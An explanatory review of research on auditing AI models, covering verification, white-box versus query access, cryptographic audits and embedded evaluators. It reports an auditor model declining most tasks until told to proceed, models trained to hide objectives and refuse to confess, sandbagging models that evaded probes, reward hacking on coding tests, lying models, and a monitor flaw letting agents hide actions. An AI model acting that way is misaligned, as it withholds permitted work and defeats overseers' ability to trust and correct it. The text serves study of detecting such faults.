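Researchers compare verification programs in an annual competition. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in the other 1,182.

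The largest network had 138 million weights, the same maximum that *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported a year earlier. Language models are transformers, a more complicated type of network that is hard to verify. The competition included two transformers that classify images, which their designers had made unusually small for this reason, with only 68,000 to 76,000 weights. For networks that its other methods could not handle, one program in the 2025 competition used conformal prediction, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

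Most proofs about images also cover very small regions. They usually show that one particular picture keeps its label if no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount, such as 1/255 of the brightness range. Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained to resist such changes. One classified 85.37% of its test pictures correctly. For changes of up to 2/255, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label would stay correct for only 60.28% of the pictures, and it reached no answer within 1,000 seconds for another 14.33%. Verifiers can cover a much larger share of the possible inputs when a network has few input variables. Some of the competition's networks for control systems had two to six, and the task was to prove them safe over the whole permitted range.

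The competition's text problems show how far these methods are from verifying a chatbot. They use two classifiers with about 4,000 weights each, one of which detects when users ask whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The proof covers only the small classifier, so it can't show that the language model gives similar numbers to every sentence with the same meaning.

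Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, and one from the winner as wrong or missing the required counterexample. Rounding also creates uncertainty, because many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the computer that runs the network rounds the numbers. In the long run, the organisers want verifiers to supply proofs that others can check.

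Even a perfect verifier could check a property only if the auditor stated it as a formula. She can write a formula for the rule that a patient's predicted risk must not fall as the number of earlier admissions rises, but nobody has one that separates harmful medical advice from helpful advice in every conversation a chatbot might have.

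## Whether access to the internals helps auditors find faults

An auditor can miss faults in a large model whether they query it or read its weights, so several research teams have tested how much internal access helps. They typically plant a known fault in a model, hide it from the auditors and count how often auditors with different kinds of access find it. The results seem to conflict. On small clinical networks, an auditor with the weights did no better than one with only the predictions. But when detectors had to tell whether an owner had swapped a model's answers, those that saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance.

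### Small clinical networks

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained neural networks with 105 to 38,401 weights on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. The networks predicted death within a month. In most of the simulations, Liu and Yang planted one relationship that medical knowledge could not help anyone guess. In one version, the risk began to rise when an invented laboratory value, l, passed 6, which added

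0.9 × max(0, l − 6)

to the log-odds of death. The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It had either the weights printed in its prompt and no tools, a calculator that could run code on the weights, or a calculator that returned only the network's predictions. Astra had to write a simpler formula that reproduced the network. Liu and Yang counted the planted relationship as found if the formula included it at half its strength or more.

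With a calculator, Astra found the planted relationship in all 39 runs, 27 with the weights and 12 with predictions only. It raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without one. Without a calculator, it succeeded in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights, but at 3,457 weights it found one of the two kinds of relationship in only one run out of three. It wrote that it could not carry out the calculations it had planned, and instead described how the network behaved around a single typical patient.

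Another test was closer to a real audit. Liu and Yang trained a network on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, as could happen if families take dying patients home. The network's log-odds of death for this group were 1.6 too low, so its predicted odds were about a fifth of what they should have been. With a calculator, Astra found the group in all six runs, three with the weights and three without. On a control network trained on complete records, it raised one false alarm, in a run with the weights. Liu and Yang, who knew what form the fault took, also wrote a script that searched the predictions exhaustively. It found the group in under a second, but put the age boundary at 70. Neither Astra nor the script could tell from the network whether these women really died less often or the records were incomplete.

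The wording of the instructions also affected the results. When Astra had no tools and a one-sentence instruction, it declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, usually on the grounds that the question had no unique answer. Liu and Yang then told it to choose the most defensible interpretation and continue, and it declined none of 24. If researchers gave different instructions to auditors with different access, they could easily mistake such a gap for an effect of access.

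Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, gave a language model the weights of small networks that screen radiotherapy requests against four rules. The language model named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks. According to Liu and Yang, querying the networks worked less well than reading their weights in that study, but the language model had no calculator and could send only a limited number of queries. They suggest that the number of queries and amount of computation allowed matter more than whether the auditor can see the weights.

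Access to the weights did not enable the language model to solve the harder problems in the radiotherapy networks. It found only one of three hidden triggers, and it cleared only two of five healthy networks without being forced to give a verdict. Simple statistics, each chosen for one type of flaw, detected the same broken rules and shifted thresholds as the language model did.

### Models trained on real patients

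Networks trained on real records also contain accidental irregularities, which can hide a planted fault or distract an auditor from it. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, used data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in the 1990s. They trained four kinds of model, including boosted trees and neural networks, on 25 facts recorded when patients joined the trial. They trained one model of each kind to predict death within six months and another to predict death or dependency at six months, making eight clean models.

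They then made 24 flawed copies. Eight underestimated the log-odds for a subgroup by 1, so a patient whose risk should have been 50% got 27%. Another eight reversed the effect of an established risk factor, such as age. The remaining eight had a sudden jump or drop of 1 in the log-odds at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

Astra audited all 32 models three times each using only queries. In the 72 runs on the 24 models with a planted flaw, it found the flaw 69 times and listed it first in 68 of those. All three misses were on the same model, the one in which the reversed risk factor had the smallest effect. Because the three runs on a model always agreed, the effective sample size is 24 models, and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 80% to 99%.

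Liu and Yang designed a script to find these three kinds of flaw, and it found all 24 flaws. The script had a list of the established risk factors. Astra didn't, but its prompt also named the three kinds of flaw. Because the flaws were large and of expected kinds, the experiment doesn't show how well either would find a small flaw or one of an unexpected kind.

Astra also reported many other problems. It made an average of 10 reports per run on a flawed model and 17.3 per run on a clean one. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 655 (60%) failed a test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. They had expected at most 10% to fail. For a jump in risk, the test required an average change of at least 0.25 in the log-odds. Of the failed reports, 412 described real effects that were too small to pass, and another 79 were true for at least 5% of patients. The other 164, or 15% of all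 checkable reports, described something Liu and Yang could not find in the model. An auditor can filter out such reports with further queries, without the weights or any patient outcomes.

Many patterns that were really in the models did not hold for patients. From the clean models, Astra listed 601 relationships that were not established risk factors. Only 68 of these (11%) held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. A conventional regression scan proposed 101 relationships, of which 28% held. After Liu and Yang discarded candidates that the training data did not support, the rates were similar (33% for Astra and 30% for the scan).

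Astra received the weights for only the two clean neural networks. The weights hardly improved its formulas, which accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' log-odds, compared with 94.7% from queries alone. Neither network had a planted flaw, so this comparison does not test whether the weights would help Astra find faults. The evidence on that comes from the simulated networks.

### Fairness, substituted answers and lies

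Goyal and colleagues varied the auditor's access, the amount of data and the size of the auditing neural network. In their fairness test, the auditor estimated the gap between two groups in how often the model predicted "yes". A gap of 1 would mean that everyone in one group received a "yes" and no one in the other did. More access reduced the error in this estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was large enough. The outputs already contain the information needed to estimate the gap.

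In another test, Goyal and colleagues imagined a dishonest owner who is asked about one case but returns the model's response to another. For each query to 1,500 small classifiers, they prepared an honest response and a substitute. The substitute came from the most similar case for which the classifier gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

Detectors that saw only the yes-or-no answers had an AUROC of 0.50, because a "no" looks the same whichever case produced it. Adding the raw score raised the average AUROC across all amounts of data and detector sizes by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added 0.05, probably because it is closest to the input and keeps details of the substituted case that later layers discard. With every layer visible, the average AUROC was only about 0.7.

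The imagined owner handed over real activations, but from a different case than the one the auditor asked about. Goyal and colleagues think it would be harder to invent several layers of activations that match a query than to change an answer, but they did not test detectors against an owner who tried to invent them. An auditor with the weights wouldn't need such a detector, because she could run the query herself and compare the answers.

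The third test used four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Researchers had told each model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and had then asked it whether statements were true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and answered wrongly about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The detectors received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

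| What the detector was trained on | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

The hidden layer nearest the output provided almost all the benefit, and each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. Internal access saved a lot of data in this test. A detector given access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts slightly outperformed one given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers.

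The detectors did much worse on kinds of lie that were not used in training, such as when a model falsely denied knowing something to a user who had expressed harmful intent. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on new kinds. When models under pressure chose a different answer from their usual one, the detectors for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. For this kind of lie, access to the hidden layers made detection worse.

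Goyal and colleagues suspect that the detectors had partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive, which can leave traces in the activations. An auditor looking for a model that lies for reasons nobody has foreseen won't have labelled examples of those lies, so the 0.67 is a better guide for her than the 0.99.

### Searching for a hidden behaviour

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with both the weights and the training data succeeded, and that the team limited to queries failed. That comparison can't show how much the weights helped, because training data can describe or demonstrate a behaviour directly, so the data alone might have been enough. To separate the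 two effects, Marks and colleagues would have needed a team with only the weights and another with queries and the training data.

AuditBench compares queries with internal access more cleanly, because none of its auditors had the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained some versions on conversations that showed the behaviour and others on documents that described it. They then trained each version not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

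An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could chat with the model in every run. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuations of raw text, with no chat format | 58.0% |
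| Messages the model writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Replies whose opening words the auditor supplies | 51.6% |
| Activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

For the three middle rows, a second AI model supplied varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it succeeded only about 35% of the time. These techniques count as black-box because they don't use activations, but they require more access than an ordinary chat window provides, since a customer there can't remove the chat format or write the start of the model's reply.

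The tools that used activations helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On these models, chat alone succeeded in 40.2% of runs, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, and raw-text continuation with varied prompts reached 86.6%. Continuation may have worked so well because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to continue text in the same style, so the queries recovered some of what was in the training data. On models with the stronger training, the white-box tools did worse on average than chat alone. When such models had learned from conversations, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

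This is weaker evidence against internal access than it may seem, because three of the white-box tools examined activations only while the model answered 50 general prompts. One hidden behaviour was to give entirely positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. If no general prompt mentions Anthropic, the activations may contain no sign of it. None of the white-box tools helped to find this behaviour. But when the model wrote messages as if it were the user, it invented people who said they worked at Anthropic. With these messages, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs for the versions with milder training.

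The agent also failed to use some of its evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming tests, but the agent went on asking general coding questions. It did better with a model that was hostile to AI regulation, where the features suggested the subject and successful runs rose from 1 to 8 out of 16. A more skilled auditor might gain more from the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that their narrow training may have left clearer traces than a fault that develops during ordinary training would.

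Activations can reveal information that a model does not give in its answers. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that had the information that its user was a woman but refused to disclose it when asked. During the refusal, its activations contained strong signals for "female". The researchers chose this example for clarity, and their auditors received some information about the secret in advance.

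### Models that hide an ability

A model might also sandbag, meaning that it does badly on purpose when tested for dangerous abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and the other team had to identify those two.

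Cedar, one of the two sandbagging models, imitated a much weaker model unless the prompt began with a hidden string. The other, Oak, performed badly only on hacking exercises, and only when the description of its tools had the usual four-space indentation. Two of the three honest models had harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives.

In the first phase, the auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying probes to the activations. They classified one model correctly. They were at least 90% confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging, and they wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. One of the honest models was a copy of the weak model they used for comparison, plus extra layers that did nothing.

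Different methods failed for different reasons. Cedar had learned to reproduce a real weak model's mistakes, so its transcripts contained nothing suspicious. Changing the prompts often improved the honest models as much as the dishonest ones. The auditors had also trained probes to tell honest statements from dishonest ones, and these gave Cedar high scores across many tests. But double negatives also raised the scores, and the auditors didn't rely on the probes. The probes did not work at all on Oak.

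In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question fully restored its abilities on that test, and the auditors identified Cedar. They ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking exercises. When Taylor and colleagues did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. But the same training improved one honest model's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, and the auditors continued to suspect that model. In the end, they classified two of the five models correctly.

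After the contest, Taylor and colleagues tested other methods, already knowing which models were sandbagging. Using sparse autoencoders and adding random noise to the activations both showed some promise. Asking the models to write messages as if they were the user, which had worked well in AuditBench, did not help. The contest had only five models and one team of auditors, too few to give reliable success rates. The rules prevented the first team from training models specifically to evade probes, so probes might do worse against a developer who did.

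Retraining worked because it changed Cedar's behaviour, and the auditors did not have to understand its weights. An owner could therefore let auditors submit training examples and query the retrained model without sharing the weights.

### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is the number of inputs. An auditor can vary each of a stroke model's 25 inputs and test all 300 pairs. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments has 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 fragments. Charnock and colleagues argue that sampling cannot cover such a space efficiently, so the results of black-box tests depend heavily on the evaluator's techniques. In AuditBench, better prompting alone raised the figure from 35.5% to 58.0%, which supports their argument.

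But the number of inputs doesn't fully explain when access matters. The classifiers in the substituted-answer test had only five inputs, and access still mattered. AuditBench used a language model with an enormous number of possible prompts, yet the best query-based tools outperformed every white-box tool.

| Experiment | Inputs | Could ordinary answers reveal the fault? | What internal access added |
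|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Yang, simulated patients | 11 or 20 | Yes | Nothing measurable |
| Goyal and colleagues, fairness | 5 | Yes | Little |
| Goyal and colleagues, substituted answers | 5 | Not from yes-or-no answers | AUROC rose from 0.50 to about 0.7 |
| Goyal and colleagues, lies | Text | Partly | A large gain on familiar lies, much less reliable on new ones |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, hidden behaviours | Text | For some behaviours | Less than better prompting |
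| Taylor and colleagues, hidden abilities | Text | Not for Cedar | A warning from probes, and exposure through retraining |

How often a fault appears in ordinary use explains more of the pattern. The women farmers made up about 4% of the simulated patients, and the flawed subgroups in the stroke models contained 6% to 13% of patients. An auditor who tries varied cases will often come across such faults. In AuditBench, the agent could also find flattery through ordinary chat, because the model flattered everyone. Cedar's hidden ability, by contrast, never appeared in ordinary answers. The auditor of the radiotherapy networks had the weights and still missed two of three triggers, so having the weights does not necessarily help with rare faults.

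The value of internal access also depends on whether the outputs define the property being audited. A fairness gap is defined by a model's outputs, so more outputs give a better estimate. Whether a reply is a lie depends partly on what the model would have said under other conditions, and whether an owner substituted an answer depends on where the answer came from. In both of these examples, a single output may be the same whether or not the fault is present, while the activations may differ.

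The auditors also differed. Liu and Yang used GPT-6 Astra with a calculator, while the AuditBench agent ran on a smaller model and often ignored useful tools. In Liu and Yang's study, another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, missed the women farmers in its only run, although it had both the weights and the calculator. Some of the differences between these experiments may therefore reflect the auditor's skill.

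To separate these causes, researchers would need to vary them one at a time with the same auditor and computing budget. They could start with the simulated patients. One set of networks could keep the fault in 4% of patients while the number of inputs rises from 20 to 2,000. Another could keep 20 inputs while the affected share falls from 4% to 0.01%. In both sets, some auditors would have the weights and others only queries. The weights should become more useful across the first set if the number of inputs matters, and across the second if rarity matters.

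To test the third cause, the researchers could keep the networks and queries the same and change only the question. Some auditors would look for a group whose risk the network underestimates, and others for answers that the owner had substituted. Every version should include networks without a fault, because auditors with more information may also raise more false alarms.

The 2025 contest run by Marks and colleagues did not show whether the weights help auditors who already have the training documents or conversations. Researchers could test this on the AuditBench models by giving some auditors the weights, some the training material, some both and some neither, while letting all of them query the models. If auditors with only the training material did as well as those with both, the success of the teams in the contest would be weak evidence for the value of weights.

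## Whether a secret model can be checked honestly

In the experiments on access, the researchers had made or chosen the models, so they knew which one they were testing. An outside auditor has to trust the owner to tell her which model she is testing. The owner may send the auditor answers from a model that customers never use, or replace a few of the answers, as the hypothetical owner did in Goyal and colleagues' experiment. Owners also resist giving the access an auditor would need to rule this out, because weights and training records can contain trade secrets and personal data.

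Volkswagen deceived American regulators for years with software that recognised emissions tests. The software used signs such as a steering wheel that hardly moved to detect that a diesel car was on a test stand, then turned the car's pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary drives, and the Environmental Protection Agency accused the company in 2015. The cars in the laboratory were the same as those customers bought, so checking that they matched would not have exposed the cheating. Similarly, if a language model can recognise a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it behaves in use, as OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) acknowledges.

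An owner can also cheat by watching what the auditor asks. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters investigation of Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that came up. This cost less than checking all advertisers.

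### Committing to one model

Cryptography can tie an owner to one model without making the model public. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, proposed that organisations publish a commitment before they make decisions. The owner takes the file that contains the model, m, adds a long random number r, and publishes

c = H(m, r)

where H is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code. Nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the file or find a second file with the same code. If a rejected applicant later goes to court, the lender gives the judge m and r. The judge recalculates the code, checks that it matches c, and runs the applicant's data through the model to see whether it really refuses her.

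The random number r is essential for small models. If each of the four numbers in the readmission formula has one decimal place and lies between −10 and 10, there are only about 1.6 billion possible formulas. Without r, a computer could hash them all and find the one that matches.

A commitment proves that the owner had this exact model when it published the code, but not that the owner uses it. A lender could commit to a fair model and decide applications with another, and only applicants whose decisions somebody rechecked would find out. Volkswagen could have committed to its engine software and still cheated, because the cheating was part of that software. For a chatbot, the commitment also has to cover the filters and the hidden instructions that the owner puts before each conversation, since changing either can change the answers while the weights stay the same.

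### Proving an answer without showing the model

Kroll and colleagues combined commitments with zero-knowledge proofs so that a model's owner would not have to hand it to a judge. The owner can use such a proof to convince an auditor that the committed model gives output y for input x, without revealing anything else about the model.

The owner first breaks the calculation into additions and multiplications, each of which becomes an equation. For the readmission patient with both risk factors, one equation states that A × B = 1, and others add up the terms to 0.3. In many proof systems, the owner then encodes all the intermediate values as polynomials and commits to them. The encoding ensures that if any step is false, two polynomials that should be equal will differ. The auditor picks a random point and checks whether the two polynomials agree there. Two different polynomials of degree d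 can agree at no more than d points. If d is a million and the auditor chooses among 2¹²⁸ points, a false calculation has less than one chance in 10³² of passing. Random numbers mixed into the polynomials keep the check from revealing the weights, but the outputs can still reveal a small model, as the readmission model's four answers do.

Computing time is the main obstacle for large models. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. Running a model of that size normally takes seconds at most. At 15 minutes each, proving the answers to 3,000 test questions one after another would take about a month, and the leading commercial models are probably much larger. Proofs for small tabular models take far less computation, so a bank could adopt them sooner than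 a chatbot company.

A proof also covers only the answers it accompanies. If the lender proves its answers to the auditor but not its decisions about customers, it can still use a different model for the customers. Godinot and colleagues describe research that addresses this by certifying fairness on the data a model receives in use. They also mention secure hardware, chips that can provide evidence of which software they are running. This avoids most of the computation that proofs require, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

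### Testing whether two services use the same model

An auditor can also look for substitution without the owner's cooperation, by comparing the answers she gets as an auditor with those she gets as an ordinary customer. If a loan model always gives identical applications the same answer, one mismatch shows that something differs. Language models usually generate words partly at random, so she has to compare many replies.

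Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a statistic that compares how similar the replies are within each service and between the two:

D = average similarity within service 1 + average similarity within service 2 − 2 × average similarity between them

Suppose the auditor repeats a yes-or-no question and scores the similarity of two replies as 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If one service answers "yes" 70% of the time and the other 50%, two replies from the first match 58% of the time, two from the second 50%, and one from each 50%. D is then 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. For identical models it would be zero, apart from chance. To see whether chance could explain the result, she shuffles the replies between the two services many times and counts how often D is at least as large.

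The test detected altered versions of a model with a median probability of 77.4%, using an average of ten replies per prompt. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven of them gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

A difference doesn't show intent, because a service may have compressed the weights to save money or updated the model between the two sets of queries. Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of polarisation, according to Godinot and colleagues. If the test finds no difference, the two models could still differ on prompts the auditor didn't try. The method also fails if the owner recognises the auditor's customer account and sends it the same polished answers.

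### Hiding which questions count

Godinot and colleagues propose a way to stop owners from adjusting just the answers that matter. Suppose a regulator allows a gap of 10 percentage points between two groups' acceptance rates, and a lender's model has a gap of 12. The auditor sends 3,000 applications from each group. If the lender changes answers to pass, it has to change at least

(true gap − allowed gap) × number of cases in the smaller group

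which is 0.02 × 3,000 = 60 of the 6,000 answers. To catch this, the auditor can include some cases whose real answers she already has, for example from an ordinary customer account. If she has 20 that the lender can't recognise, she has an 18% chance that at least one is among the changed answers.

In the proposed audit, she and the lender instead agree on a larger set of, say, 60,000 applications, half from each group. The lender records its answer to each one and commits to the whole table. She then uses a technique called private information retrieval to draw 6,000 of the answers without revealing which ones. For each answer she wants, she sends an encrypted list with a 1 in that answer's position and a 0 in every other. The lender multiplies each encrypted number by the answer in that position and adds up the results, without being able to read any of them. Every answer except the one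 she chose is multiplied by zero, so when she decrypts the total, she gets that answer.

The lender now has to change answers across the whole table. To pass with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to change

(true gap − allowed gap + √(2 ln(4/δ)/n)) × N

answers, where n is the size of the smaller group in the audit and N its size in the table. For a 95% chance, this comes to about 2,220 changes, or 3.7% of the table. The auditor's chance of catching one with her 20 known cases rises to 53%.

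Most of that gain comes from the safety margin under the square root. A lender that accepted roughly even odds of passing could get by with changing only 600 of the 60,000 answers, which is still 1%, so she would catch it no more often than before. The formula also gives a sufficient number of changes, and a careful lender might reach 95% with fewer. Hiding the questions therefore makes the lender choose between a higher risk of failing the audit and a higher risk that she catches it cheating.

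On the credit, reoffending and hate-speech data sets, the calculated chance of detection often roughly doubled. It stayed very small for the hate-speech data, even with 50 known cases, because the smaller language group made up only 8% of the table and a few changes could close its gap. The cryptography is fast, taking about 0.12 seconds to retrieve an answer from a one-gibibyte table and 3.6 seconds from an eight-gibibyte one.

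The lender still knows it is being audited. It could fill in the whole table with a fairer model that it never uses for actual lending decisions, and only the known cases could expose that.

### Letting the owner do most of the evaluation

Some audits take a lot of work because a person has to judge each answer. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies how an auditor can leave most of this work to a model owner she doesn't trust.

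Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a chatbot gives harmful medical advice. She draws 4,600 conversations at random, enough to estimate the rate to within 2 percentage points. The owner pays experts to judge them all and reports that 1% are harmful. If the true figure for those conversations is 5%, at least 184 of the reported judgements must be false. After the owner has reported, she picks 75 of the conversations at random and has her own expert recheck them. The chance that this recheck misses every false judgement is about 5%. To be as likely to catch a gap half as large between the reported and true rates, she would need about 150 checks, whereas doubling the precision of an estimate she made herself would take four times as many conversations.

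In general, if g is the gap between an acceptable result and one the auditor must reject, the auditor needs on the order of 1/g evaluations and the owner needs on the order of 1/g². Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol of this kind can do fundamentally better. They also designed versions in which the two sides exchange much less data. When the cases come from real use, the auditor still has to collect about 1/g² of them herself. She can avoid this by using artificial cases generated from a shared random number, but results on artificial cases may not hold for real ones.

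Honest experts also disagree. If the owner's experts and the auditor's experts give opposite judgements on 1% of conversations and agree on the rest, g has to be more than 2 percentage points, or the auditor might mistake honest disagreement for lying.

The proofs assume that nobody changes the model during the audit, so they need a commitment or something similar. They also concern averages, such as accuracy, calibration or differences between groups. An owner can honestly prove that a chatbot gives harmful advice in 1% of conversations without anyone learning of a backdoor that none of the 4,600 test conversations triggered.

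### Access that leaves the weights where they are

Auditors can look inside a model without taking a copy. Casper and colleagues suggest interfaces that let an auditor run any calculation on the weights while the weights stay on the owner's servers. The auditor could develop her tests on a mock model that she can see in full, then submit them for the owner to run on the real one.

These interfaces are hard to design because some results reveal the weights indirectly. For example, an auditor who could see an activation and its product with a weight could work out the weight by division. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure that lets owners object to particular requests and has somebody rule on the objections. An owner that runs the auditor's code can also return false results, so these interfaces protect the owner's secrets better than they protect the auditor from deception.

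They also propose a secure site at the company, where auditors could work with the full model but not take it away. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear facilities in person, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Financial auditors see confidential accounts under contracts that forbid disclosure, and American law restricts their conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that similar rules could make the risk of leaks by auditors about the same as the risk of leaks by employees. Employees may even be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers.

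### Outside investigators at OpenAI

OpenAI tried on-site access in the summer of 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, but could read internal code and talk to some of the technical staff. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

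The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in had different limits. According to METR, it focused on the week of 7 to 13 July and left out earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. METR took no payment. Reuters reports that OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, and that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after pointing out gaps. The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

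OpenAI removed non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings, said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators after future incidents had influenced how they wrote and edited the report. An auditor who depends on the goodwill of a model's owner can feel this pressure even if the owner never asks for a change.

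### The dispute over embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, with the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". OpenAI also published principles for assessors, and *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include time to fix problems before publication.

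The companies and the evaluators soon disagreed about what this meant. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information but not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Such disputes are difficult because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For instance, a description of how a company trains its models could help a competitor and also explain why a model deceives people.

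Stricter terms had been normal. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table gives the main terms.

| Organisation | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI pre-approves the staff it can interview |
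| METR | Look for unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a further assessment of monitoring still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internals during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

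OpenAI says assessors receive, as each task requires, "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of these resources, which includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training. This access goes far beyond queries and includes much of the outside-the-box access that Casper and colleagues found missing from audits in 2024.

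In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff were due to start in early December, without payment from OpenAI. Transluce controls its report, though OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information. It will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so if Transluce finds a fault only in an unreleased model, the committee will learn of it but the public will not.

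Apollo's terms for interviewing OpenAI employees, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, are unusual. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction protects OpenAI from one employee's mistaken remarks, but an employee who knows of a problem may have no documents to prove it.

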